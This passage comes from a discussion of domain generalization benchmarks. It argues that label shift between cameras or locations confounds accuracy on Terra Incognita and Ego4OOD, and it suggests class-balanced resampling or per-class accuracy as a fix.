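The defence also applies only to researchers who remove the shift. Koh and colleagues balance Camelyon17 and say so. Accuracy on Terra Incognita or Ego4OOD is affected by any label shift between cameras or locations, and the papers that use these datasets don't separate this effect from that of appearance. A method's score there depends partly on which classes it gets wrong and how common those classes are in each test domain. Resampling the test domains to equal class proportions, or reporting accuracy for each class, would remove this effect without any new data.
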